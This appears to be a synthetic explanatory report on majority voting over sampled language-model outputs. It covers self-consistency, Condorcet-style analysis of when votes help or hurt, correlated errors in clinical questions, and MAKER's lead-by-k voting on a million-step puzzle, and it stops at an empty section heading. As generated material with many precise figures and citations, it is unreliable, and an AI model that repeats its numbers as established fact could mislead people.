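# Majority voting over sampled model outputs as a safeguard for high-stakes decisions

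## What is a majority vote over model outputs?

A majority vote over model outputs turns many answers from AI language models into one decision. A designer puts the same question to one model several times, or to several models once each, and takes the most frequent answer. The method needs no extra training and no access to a model's inner workings, so it appeals to people who want fewer errors from a system they cannot rebuild. However, the most frequent answer can still be incorrect, as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) points out at the start of its experiments on competition mathematics.

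In this report, a sample is one answer drawn from a model with some randomness, so a second sample can differ from the first. The most common answer wins, so a "majority" in this literature can be well under half of the samples. The vote share, or agreement, is the fraction of samples that give the winning answer.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, is called sampling.

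A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that at temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above zero, it in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.84 and 0.16, so the software picks the more probable token more often. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding.

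Most of the models discussed here also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. These steps give random variation more opportunities to change the answer. One different word early in a calculation can lead to a different method and a different result. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites earlier evidence that a model's score can shift by several percentage points between runs with the same settings. Reasoning models show the largest shifts because a small early difference can grow over many steps.

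Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked one large open model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because servers handle many users' requests in batches. The size of a batch changes with the load, and this changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. When the company rewrote the code to remove the effect of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This variation is mostly a nuisance for voting, so a designer who wants useful differences between samples sets the temperature above zero.

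### Self-consistency step by step

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, the best-known form of the vote. The designer prompts one model to reason in steps, draws several samples, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the answer that occurs most often.

A problem from the 2022 paper shows how the vote count works. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? The first two rows below are based on samples that Wang and colleagues published, and the other three are hypothetical.

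| Sample | Reasoning | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 25 |
| 2 | The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45, and 45 − 20 = 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 |
| 4 | The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 20 + 15 = 35, and 60 − 35 = 25 | 25 |

The tally is three votes for 25, one for 40 and one for 45. The method returns 25, which is correct, with 60% of the votes. If the fifth answer had been 35, then 25 would still have won with two of the five votes. A fifth answer of 40 would have caused a tie, and the designer would have needed a tie-breaking rule.

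The method rests on a hypothesis by Wang and colleagues that correct lines of reasoning agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. In the table, three different lines of reasoning reach 25, while the two faulty ones each leave out a different step and reach different numbers. The next section derives the conditions that determine how far the hypothesis holds and what follows when it does not.

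Extracting the answer from each output is not always trivial. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues used a short program that took the first number after the words "The answer is". *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) describes a version with six samples in which a second language model, running with almost no randomness, counts the votes. Any counting method must treat "25", "25 miles" and "twenty-five" as the same answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends consensus methods for tasks where answers can be matched reliably. Diagnosis codes and yes-or-no rulings are easy to match, but paragraphs of legal advice can be matched reliably only if someone first defines what it means for two of them to agree.

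Majority voting also counts each sample's final answer without checking its reasoning. In the 2022 paper, the model was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous US city called Albany. One sample correctly answered no but based this on slightly wrong population figures, and its vote counted as much as any other. The explanation given with a winning answer may therefore be unsound.

### The 2022 result and the practice of 2026

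Wang and colleagues tested the method on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5% of these problems when it gave one greedy answer to each. Voting over 40 samples per problem, drawn at temperature 0.7, raised this to 74.4%. The error rate fell from 43.5% to 25.6%, a net reduction of about two fifths.

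The gain varied by model and by type of question. On the same problems, the far smaller UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. On a test of commonsense knowledge, PaLM-540B gained less than two points.

The eighteen-point gain on school problems in 2022 is poor evidence of how much a vote would add to a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models of 2022 wrote out their reasoning when prompted to, typically in a few sentences. OpenAI now trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond, and according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they learn in training to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes. A model may now correct within a single sample some of the mistakes that once took a vote to fix. Models can also solve harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports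 that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Companies now sell modes that run several attempts in parallel. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in 2026, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses what OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* calls parallel test-time compute, or extra computation run in parallel while the model answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro likewise shares its underlying model with GPT-6 Astra and runs in a "pro" mode at extra cost, according to the *GPT-6 Astra Pro* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models.

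Parallel attempts do not have to end in a vote. A commenter on the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* suggests approximating OpenAI's pro setting by querying the ordinary model many times and asking a model to choose the best response. This method can select an answer that appeared only once over one that appeared nine times.

### Who votes, and on what

Self-consistency is a vote among answers from a single model. Wang and colleagues called it a "self-ensemble" to distinguish it from the older practice of combining separately trained models. In a multi-model vote, different models answer the same question and the most frequent answer wins. The hope is that models trained differently will make different mistakes.

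A majority vote over model outputs counts how often independent attempts reach the same answer, whereas a panel of judges votes on whether a single answer is acceptable. For example, one model might draft a treatment plan and three others mark it acceptable or unacceptable. The plan passes if most of the judges accept it, even if none of them would have written the same plan.

Real systems mix these designs. *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), from the software project Grainulation, describes one example. Five small models each answered a question and cited passages in support. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then judged whether each passage supported the answer, and a fixed rule chose the final answer, starting from the one with the most votes. The larger model did not vote and was closer to a verifier, a check that can tell right answers from wrong ones regardless of how often they occur, such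 as running code to see whether it works. It was an incomplete verifier because it checked whether the passages supported the answer, not whether the answer was true. Grainulation gives the example of a passage that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, which supports the answer "Sydney" even though the capital is Canberra.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether any of these votes helps depends largely on the kind of error. A random error is one that some samples make and others do not. In the bike trip problem, PaLM-540B's single greedy answer was 40 miles, because the model subtracted the first 20 miles but not the last 15. Both of the samples that Wang and colleagues printed beside it gave the correct answer, 25. A vote can help here because the correct answer is already common among the samples.

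A systematic error is one that most samples, or most models, make in the same way on the same question. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a clinician acted on them. On the 15 worst questions, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models chose such an option when they had no reference material. On the question with the highest rate, 33 of the 34 models did so, which means at most one was right and no committee of three drawn from the group could have had two correct votes.

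Repeated sampling did little better. Wind and colleagues took eight of the models and replaced each one's greedy answer with a majority vote over 20 samples, or fewer for two of the models. Without reference material, average accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and the rate of high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. On a 200-question test, that is an average of between one and two more correct answers per model and less than one fewer high-risk error. The models evidently repeated most of their mistakes when asked again.

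A majority vote cannot return an answer that no sample contains. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* identifies missing correct answers as a limit on every method that only selects among samples already drawn. At worst, correlated samples can turn extra votes into what *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* calls "a confident shared error". A user who sees nineteen of twenty samples agree has less reason to check the answer.

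### What changes when the stakes are high

A decision is high-stakes when an error is seriously harmful and hard to reverse, and when some errors do far more harm than others. AI companies' usage policies define high-stakes decisions by their effects on people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine, credit, employment, migration and critical infrastructure. The policy covers steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services.

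Average accuracy is an incomplete guide in such settings because it treats all wrong answers as equal. A hospital that chose between two systems on accuracy alone could pick the one that makes more dangerous mistakes. Wind and colleagues gave the 34 models material from a radiology reference site, once through a single lookup and once through a longer process of searching and reasoning. The longer process raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but it also raised the rate of high-risk errors from 9.6% to 10.3% and the rate of harmful wrong answers that the models repeated consistently from 5.7% to 8.0%.

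A plain majority vote ignores how closely the samples were split. If three samples out of five favour sending a patient home and two favour admission, the result is to send the patient home, just as it would be if all five had agreed. But on the GSM8K maths benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher where more of the samples agreed, and they proposed using low agreement as a sign of doubt.

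A system that can detect uncertainty can abstain or defer instead of answering. Abstention means declining to answer a case. Deferral means passing the case to a person or another model to decide, as a human review requirement does. Both reduce the number of cases the system decides itself, with the aim of making fewer errors on those it does decide. Voting can be used to trigger either one. In a benchmark of six reliability layers, reported in November 2026 in InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, voting did not recover any accuracy and only withheld doubtful records.

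## When does a majority of samples beat one sample?

On any one question, a majority vote over many samples beats a single sample if the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, voting makes that error more likely. Both results come from the mathematics of juries, which also explains why extra samples can raise a system's average accuracy at first and then lower it.

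### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about how often the majority of a jury is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists three assumptions behind it. The jury chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Every juror has the same probability of choosing correctly, which is above one half. The jurors are right or wrong independently, so learning that one juror was right does not change the chance that another was. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the jury grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches 1.

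For samples from a language model, let p be the probability that one sample is correct and q = 1 − p the probability that it is wrong. If n is odd, the probability that most of n samples are correct is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × q^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With p = 0.9 and three samples, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the chance that exactly two are correct is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The vote is therefore right 97.2% of the time, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%.

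Under the same formula, majority voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. With p = 0.4, three samples produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and the figure approaches zero as n grows, so one sample is best. An even number of samples is no more accurate than the odd number below it. For example, four samples are exactly as accurate as three if a coin toss settles ties between two answers.

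### More than two possible answers

Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that Condorcet's result extends to votes among any number of options, where the correct option can win with less than half the votes. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than to choose any single wrong one, the probability that the correct option gets the most votes approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

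The proof uses the law of large numbers. As independent samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability in a single sample. With unlimited samples, the vote therefore returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree more often than incorrect ones can be stated exactly. The correct answer must be more probable than each wrong answer, but not necessarily more probable than all of them combined.

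A correct answer with a probability of 30% can therefore win when the errors scatter over several wrong answers, as in the left-hand case below, where four wrong answers have probabilities of 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%. In the right-hand case, a correct answer with a probability of 45% can lose because every wrong sample gives the same answer, with a probability of 55%. The left-hand figures for 11 or more samples come from List and Goodin and count only outright wins. The right-hand figures follow from the binomial formula.

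| Samples | Chance of a correct vote: 30% correct, errors scattered | Chance of a correct vote: 45% correct, errors identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 11 | 36% | 37% |
| 51 | 65% | 24% |
| 101 | 81% | 16% |
| 301 | 98% | 4% |

Scattered errors are common in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a public set of samples in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but the model gave it more than half the time on only 20%. On the 25% of problems where the correct answer led without a majority, it did so only because the errors were spread over several wrong answers.

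The number of samples a vote needs depends on the top-two gap, which is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the second most likely. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound that covers ordinary temperature sampling. With n independent samples, A possible answers and a top-two gap of γ, the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least

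1 − (A − 1) × e^(−nγ²/2).

Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. With five possible answers, a 95% guarantee takes 36 samples if the gap is 0.5 and almost 900 if it is 0.1. The bound is conservative. In the left-hand case above, where the gap is also 0.1, 301 samples were enough for 98%. The bound also holds when the most likely answer is wrong, so a wide gap makes the result stable but not necessarily correct.

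A small vote can help on a question where a large vote would fail. Suppose there are three samples and a random draw settles any three-way tie. The correct answer wins if at least two samples give it, and it wins one time in three if all the samples differ and one is correct. Its total probability of winning is p + p(p − s), where p is the probability that a single sample is correct and s is the probability that two samples agree. Three samples therefore beat one whenever p is greater than s. For example, let the correct answer have a probability of 30%, one wrong answer 35%, and seven other wrong answers 5% each. Then s is 0.23, and three samples raise accuracy from 30% to 32.1%, although accuracy would fall toward zero as the number of samples grew.

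### Why average accuracy is not enough

The condition has to hold on each question separately, and a model's average accuracy is not enough to tell whether it does. For example, three models could each score 60% with one sample on a test with two possible answers per question. A model with a 60% chance of being right on every question would approach 100% with enough votes. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest would stay at 60%. A model that is always right on one third of the questions and has a 40% chance on the others would fall toward 33%.

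A short calculation shows how fast these changes happen. Start with 2m − 1 samples on a question with two possible answers, then add two more. The new samples can change the result only if the vote was as close as possible, which can happen in two ways:

- The correct answer was one vote short of a majority, with m − 1 votes, and both new samples are correct. The probability of this is C(2m − 1, m − 1) × p^(m − 1) × q^m × p².
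- The correct answer had a bare majority, with m votes, and both new samples are wrong. The probability of this is C(2m − 1, m) × p^m × q^(m − 1) × q².

C(2m − 1, m − 1) and C(2m − 1, m) are equal, so subtracting the loss from the gain leaves

change in accuracy = C(2m − 1, m) × (pq)^m × (p − q).

On a question with two possible answers, where each sample is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, every extra pair of votes makes the majority more accurate if p is above one half and less accurate if p is below. The effect of each extra pair shrinks more slowly when pq is larger, and pq is largest when p is one half. At p = 0.9, pq is 0.09 and the gains soon become negligible, whereas at p = 0.4, pq is 0.24 and the losses continue through many more votes.

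### A mixture of easy and hard questions

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of voting on a mix of easy and hard questions. A question is easy if a majority vote over unlimited samples would answer it correctly, and hard if it would not. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, each question has two possible answers. A share α of the questions are easy, and each sample is correct on them with probability p₁, which is above one half. The rest are hard, and the probability for those is p₂, which is below one half.

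Suppose that 70% of questions are easy, with p₁ = 0.9, and 30% are hard, with p₂ = 0.4. The last column of the table below shows what Condorcet's formula predicts if we assume that the average accuracy of 75% applies to every question.

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
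| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 78.5% | 92.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 77.9% | 95.1% |
| 23 | 100.0% | 16.4% | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% | 100% |

When the number of samples rises from one to three, gains on easy questions add 5.0 percentage points to overall accuracy and losses on hard questions subtract 1.4. From five to seven, the gains add 0.4 points and the losses subtract 0.8. With five samples, the majority vote already gets almost all the easy questions right, but its accuracy on the hard ones is still falling.

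With 23 samples, the system is about as accurate as it was with one, but it makes different mistakes. A single sample gets 25 of every 100 questions wrong, and seven of those are easy. With 23 samples, nearly all the errors are on hard questions, and repeating the vote would usually produce the same errors. Even the best vote, with five samples, makes more mistakes on hard questions than a single sample does. If an error on a hard question is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as an error on an easy one, the five-sample vote increases the expected harm even though it improves accuracy.

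### The best number of samples

In the mixed case, two more votes raise overall accuracy as long as the gain on easy questions is greater than the loss on hard ones. Writing q₁ for 1 − p₁ and q₂ for 1 − p₂, the condition is

α(2p₁ − 1)(p₁q₁)^m > (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)(p₂q₂)^m.

Chen and colleagues set the two sides equal and solved for the number of samples at which the gains run out:

n* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂q₂ / (p₁q₁)].

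For the 70/30 example, this gives 2 × ln(9.33) / ln(2.67) = 4.55. The nearest odd number is five, which matches the table. Chen and colleagues also tested the formula in simulations with 15 combinations of difficulty, and it predicted the best number of votes each time. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions and p₂ = 0.4, the best number was seven when p₁ was 0.75 and 15 when p₁ was 0.65. More votes are worthwhile when the model is less reliable on the easy questions, because there are more random errors to remove. But a designer can estimate these probabilities only from cases with known answers, and the estimates hold only if future cases are similar.

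The inequality also shows when accuracy will rise and then fall. If p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, as in the example, p₁ is further from one half than p₂ is. The product p₁q₁ is then smaller than p₂q₂, so the gains on easy questions fade faster than the losses on hard ones. Whether accuracy rises at all depends on the first extra pair of votes. Setting m = 1 in the inequality shows that this pair helps if

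α > (1 − 2p₂)p₂q₂ / [(2p₁ − 1)p₁q₁ + (1 − 2p₂)p₂q₂].

In the example, the threshold is 0.048 / (0.072 + 0.048), or 40%. If more than 40% of the questions are easy and at least some are hard, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. If 40% or fewer are easy, no vote beats a single sample.

Theorem 2 in Chen and colleagues' preprint appears to have this inequality reversed. As printed, it implies that accuracy rises steadily when the share of easy questions is above the threshold, and rises and then falls when the share is below it. The 70/30 example contradicts this, because its share of easy questions is well above 40% and its accuracy still peaks at five samples.

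The preprint's simulations support the corrected version. When p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, the losses on hard questions shrink faster than the gains on easy ones as votes are added, so accuracy can fall and then rise. Chen and colleagues simulated such a case with p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.1, for which the threshold is about 45%. Accuracy rose steadily when 60% of the questions were easy, but fell at first and then rose when 40% were easy. The error does not affect the formula for n*, which follows from the gain from adding two votes.

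### The experiments with GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering school physics, expert-written science, common misconceptions and fact-checking. For each question, they collected 400 answers at a temperature of 0.1. They simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from these answers, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

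In the fact-checking set, the model had to decide whether the evidence for each of 500 claims supported it, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Overall accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. Chen and colleagues found that more votes raised accuracy on easy claims and lowered it on hard ones. On one easy claim, a single sample was correct 67% of the time. On one hard claim, a single sample was correct 34% of the time but chose a particular wrong option 56% of the time, so a very large vote would almost always choose that wrong option.

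The simulated votes drew independently from stored answers, so the experiment shows the effect of mixing easy and hard questions but does not test whether a model's samples are independent. The experiment also used a low temperature of 0.1, at which most samples already repeat the model's most likely answer, so voting can change less than at the temperature of 0.7 that Wang and colleagues used.

Newer models' scores can also rise and then fall as votes are added. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged whether coding agents had met set requirements. Compared with one vote, its score was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine.

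### What independence means for samples

In the 70/30 example, the average accuracy is 75% and the model produces each sample separately, but the accuracy of the majority vote never exceeds 79%. This is because errors can cluster on certain questions even when the samples for each question are independent.

For a given question, samples from one model are independent if the software draws each one separately from the same prompt. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines its version of voting this way. Asking for five answers in one conversation breaks this independence, because the model produces each later answer with the earlier ones in its input.

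When one sample answers a randomly chosen question incorrectly, a second sample on the same question is more likely to be wrong too. In the 70/30 example, a sample is wrong 25% of the time overall, but 46% of the time when an earlier sample on the same question was wrong. This is because the first error is evidence that the question is hard, not because the first sample influences the second.

Bay and Yearick measured both effects as correlations, where 0 means that one sample's correctness carries no information about another's, and 1 means that the samples on each problem are either all right or all wrong. The small Llama model's success rate on a given problem varied across five separate sessions barely more than chance would produce, and the resulting correlation was about 0.0007. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of about 0.40 for that model, and between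 0.41 and 0.61 for two larger Llama models on school and competition mathematics. In the 70/30 example, the correlation from difficulty is 0.28.

Jurors who vote in secret can still make the same mistake if they all heard the same misleading witness. Samples from one model can also err together because of shared causes such as the wording of the question, any reference material and the model's training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a resulting tension between Condorcet's assumptions that voters are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Independence becomes plausible if the analysis holds the shared causes fixed, but some sets of causes are misleading, and under those each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

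A later jury theorem in the same entry allows for misleading cases. It assumes that easy cases are at least as common as hard cases at the same distance from one half, such as questions with p = 0.6 compared with questions with p = 0.4. Majority accuracy then rises with the number of voters, but its limit is the share of cases where a voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share of evenly balanced cases.

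The 70/30 example breaks this assumption, because 30% of its questions have p = 0.4 and none have p = 0.6. If p₁ were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the assumption would hold. Accuracy would then be 54.0% with one sample and 55.9% with three, and it would rise towards 70% with every extra pair of samples. This weaker model would still always be less accurate than the original model (p₁ = 0.9) with the same number of samples.

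Both models have the same 70% limit because, for each, the correct answer is the more likely one on 70% of questions. More samples cannot change that share. To raise it, a designer has to change the prompt, the reference material or the model, or combine models that make different mistakes (an option examined in a later section).

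## How did voting carry a million-step task without an error?

In November 2025 a system called MAKER completed a puzzle of 1,048,575 consecutive steps with no errors, using a small language model that gets about one step in 450 wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. MAKER prompts the model for one step at a time, takes a vote on every step and discards samples that look unreliable. The result also depended on features of the puzzle that many real decisions lack.

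The puzzle was Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution in one response failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). Cognizant's AI lab built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin.

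### One move per call

Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates add up. A model that gets 99.78% of steps right makes its first mistake after about 450 steps on average, and its chance of a million correct steps in a row is effectively zero. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes per step as a task gets longer, and that they err more often when their input contains their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same weakness.

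MAKER starts a new call for each step. The prompt gives the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and the software puts both into the next prompt but leaves out the reasoning from earlier steps.

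Short steps also make voting affordable, because MAKER counts two samples as agreeing only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. Suppose the model is 99% accurate per step and the designer wants a 95% chance of a flawless run. By the paper's cost formula, the run would cost about twice as much with 100 steps per call as with one, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

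On each step, MAKER draws samples until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the step is settled if the first three samples agree. If one of them differs, the vote is two to one, and two more votes for the leading answer would settle the step at four to one.

Meyerson and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, the correct answer wins with probability

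P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This is because swapping the correct and wrong votes in any sequence where the correct answer wins gives an equally long sequence where the wrong answer wins. The original has exactly k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the correct answer wins. At p = 0.99, a single sample has odds of 99 to 1 of being correct, and a vote with k = 3 has odds of 99³, or 970,299, to 1.

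A run is flawless only if the correct answer wins the vote on all s steps, which has probability P^s. The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle, first at 99% accuracy per step and then at the accuracy the team measured.

| Accuracy per step | k | Chance that a vote goes wrong | Expected wrong votes per run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | about 0% |
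| 99% | 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 99.78% | 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 99.78% | 3 | 1 in 93 million | 0.01 | 99% |

### Why a lead of three was enough

Before the full run, the team estimated error rates on a random set of steps. At a temperature of 0.1, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 0.22% of them. The smallest k that gives a probability t of a flawless run is

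k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

For t = 0.95, the formula gives 2.75, so the team set k to 3. If per-step accuracy were 99%, the formula would give 3.66, and k would have to be 4.

Lead-by-k voting achieves this reliability with few samples because it draws extra ones only when the first few disagree. At the measured error rate, it uses an expected 3.01 samples per step. A fixed vote over three samples would use almost as many but choose the wrong answer about 15 times in a million-step run.

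The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. At the measured error rate, k = 3 is enough for up to 4.8 million steps with a 95% chance of success, and k = 4 is enough for about 2.2 billion. Estimates by Meyerson and colleagues for the 20-disk puzzle show that the model's accuracy affects the cost much more.

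| Model | Errors per step | k needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | no k works | – |

The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest estimated cost, but the team chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable over millions of calls.

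The full run finished without an error, but one success is weak evidence for a 99% success rate, since a system with a 70% chance of success would usually pass a single trial too. The votes on individual steps are better evidence because there were over a million of them. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

### Discarding suspect samples

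MAKER throws away a sample and draws another if the response is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. They had noticed that the model sometimes made an early mistake and then kept repeating the same reasoning. In one long sample, it misread which disks it could move, found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and went back over the same options until it reached the token limit.

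Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the overall error rate. The larger benefit was fewer steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, the team would have expected one or two such steps in the whole run. There were many more when the software accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when it discarded both.

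The format check also tested part of the answer's content. It rejected any position that did not contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, so a sample that lost a disk never reached the vote. The check was therefore a partial verifier, which a designer can write only for a task whose valid answers have known properties.

### Did errors cluster on particular steps?

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate. As an early check, the team ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step was wrong in both runs. At an error rate of 0.22%, independent errors would fall on the same step in both runs only about one time in 20, so the result fits the assumption. But the test covered less than 1% of the puzzle and would probably have missed a few unusually hard steps.

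The full run contained a few difficult steps. The worst was step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg and place it on disk 13. In the incorrect samples that the paper prints, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 to that peg.

Two wrong answers competed with the correct one on this step. Both contained the same illegal move, but one listed disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and the other listed it at the top. MAKER counts votes for the move and the resulting position together, so it treated them as separate answers. Voting on the move alone would have combined their votes. The correct answer won, and its lead grew when the team drew more samples afterwards.

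### A shorter puzzle that defeated the vote

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a row of 2n + 1 cells, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and sampled answers until one led by three votes, but did not discard suspect samples.

OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of runs with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-checker puzzle takes only 195 moves. Length alone does not explain the failures, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved every run with 14 checkers a side, none with 15 and 96% with 16.

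The errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. On most steps the models were almost never wrong, but on some, o4-mini (with 12 or more checkers a side) and GPT-5.2 (with 15) were wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. On such steps, raising k in the lead-by-k vote makes the correct answer less likely to win. If a step has p = 0.4 and the wrong samples agree, the correct answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10. The whole run can't succeed more often than that step does, however reliable the other steps are. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step.

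The difference seems to come from how the two puzzles are written as text. Each disk in Towers of Hanoi is numbered, but checkers of the same colour are identical. The models usually chose the right checker move but then miscounted when they wrote out the new position. On its two hardest steps with 13 checkers a side, o4-mini mostly omitted one red checker from a long row. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the cells, but they did not test this.

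They also doubt that MAKER's red flags would catch systematic errors. A simple check would catch this one, however, because a position with a missing checker has the wrong number of cells. MAKER's format check rejected positions with missing disks in the same way. Checkers Jumping is therefore strong evidence against relying on the vote alone, but it does not test the complete MAKER method.

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy was to change the prompt on hard steps. When the first samples for a step disagreed, their system asked for sequences of eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It then counted the moves these sequences implied for the disputed step. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers a side from zero to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so voting across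 models might also help.

### Less regular tasks

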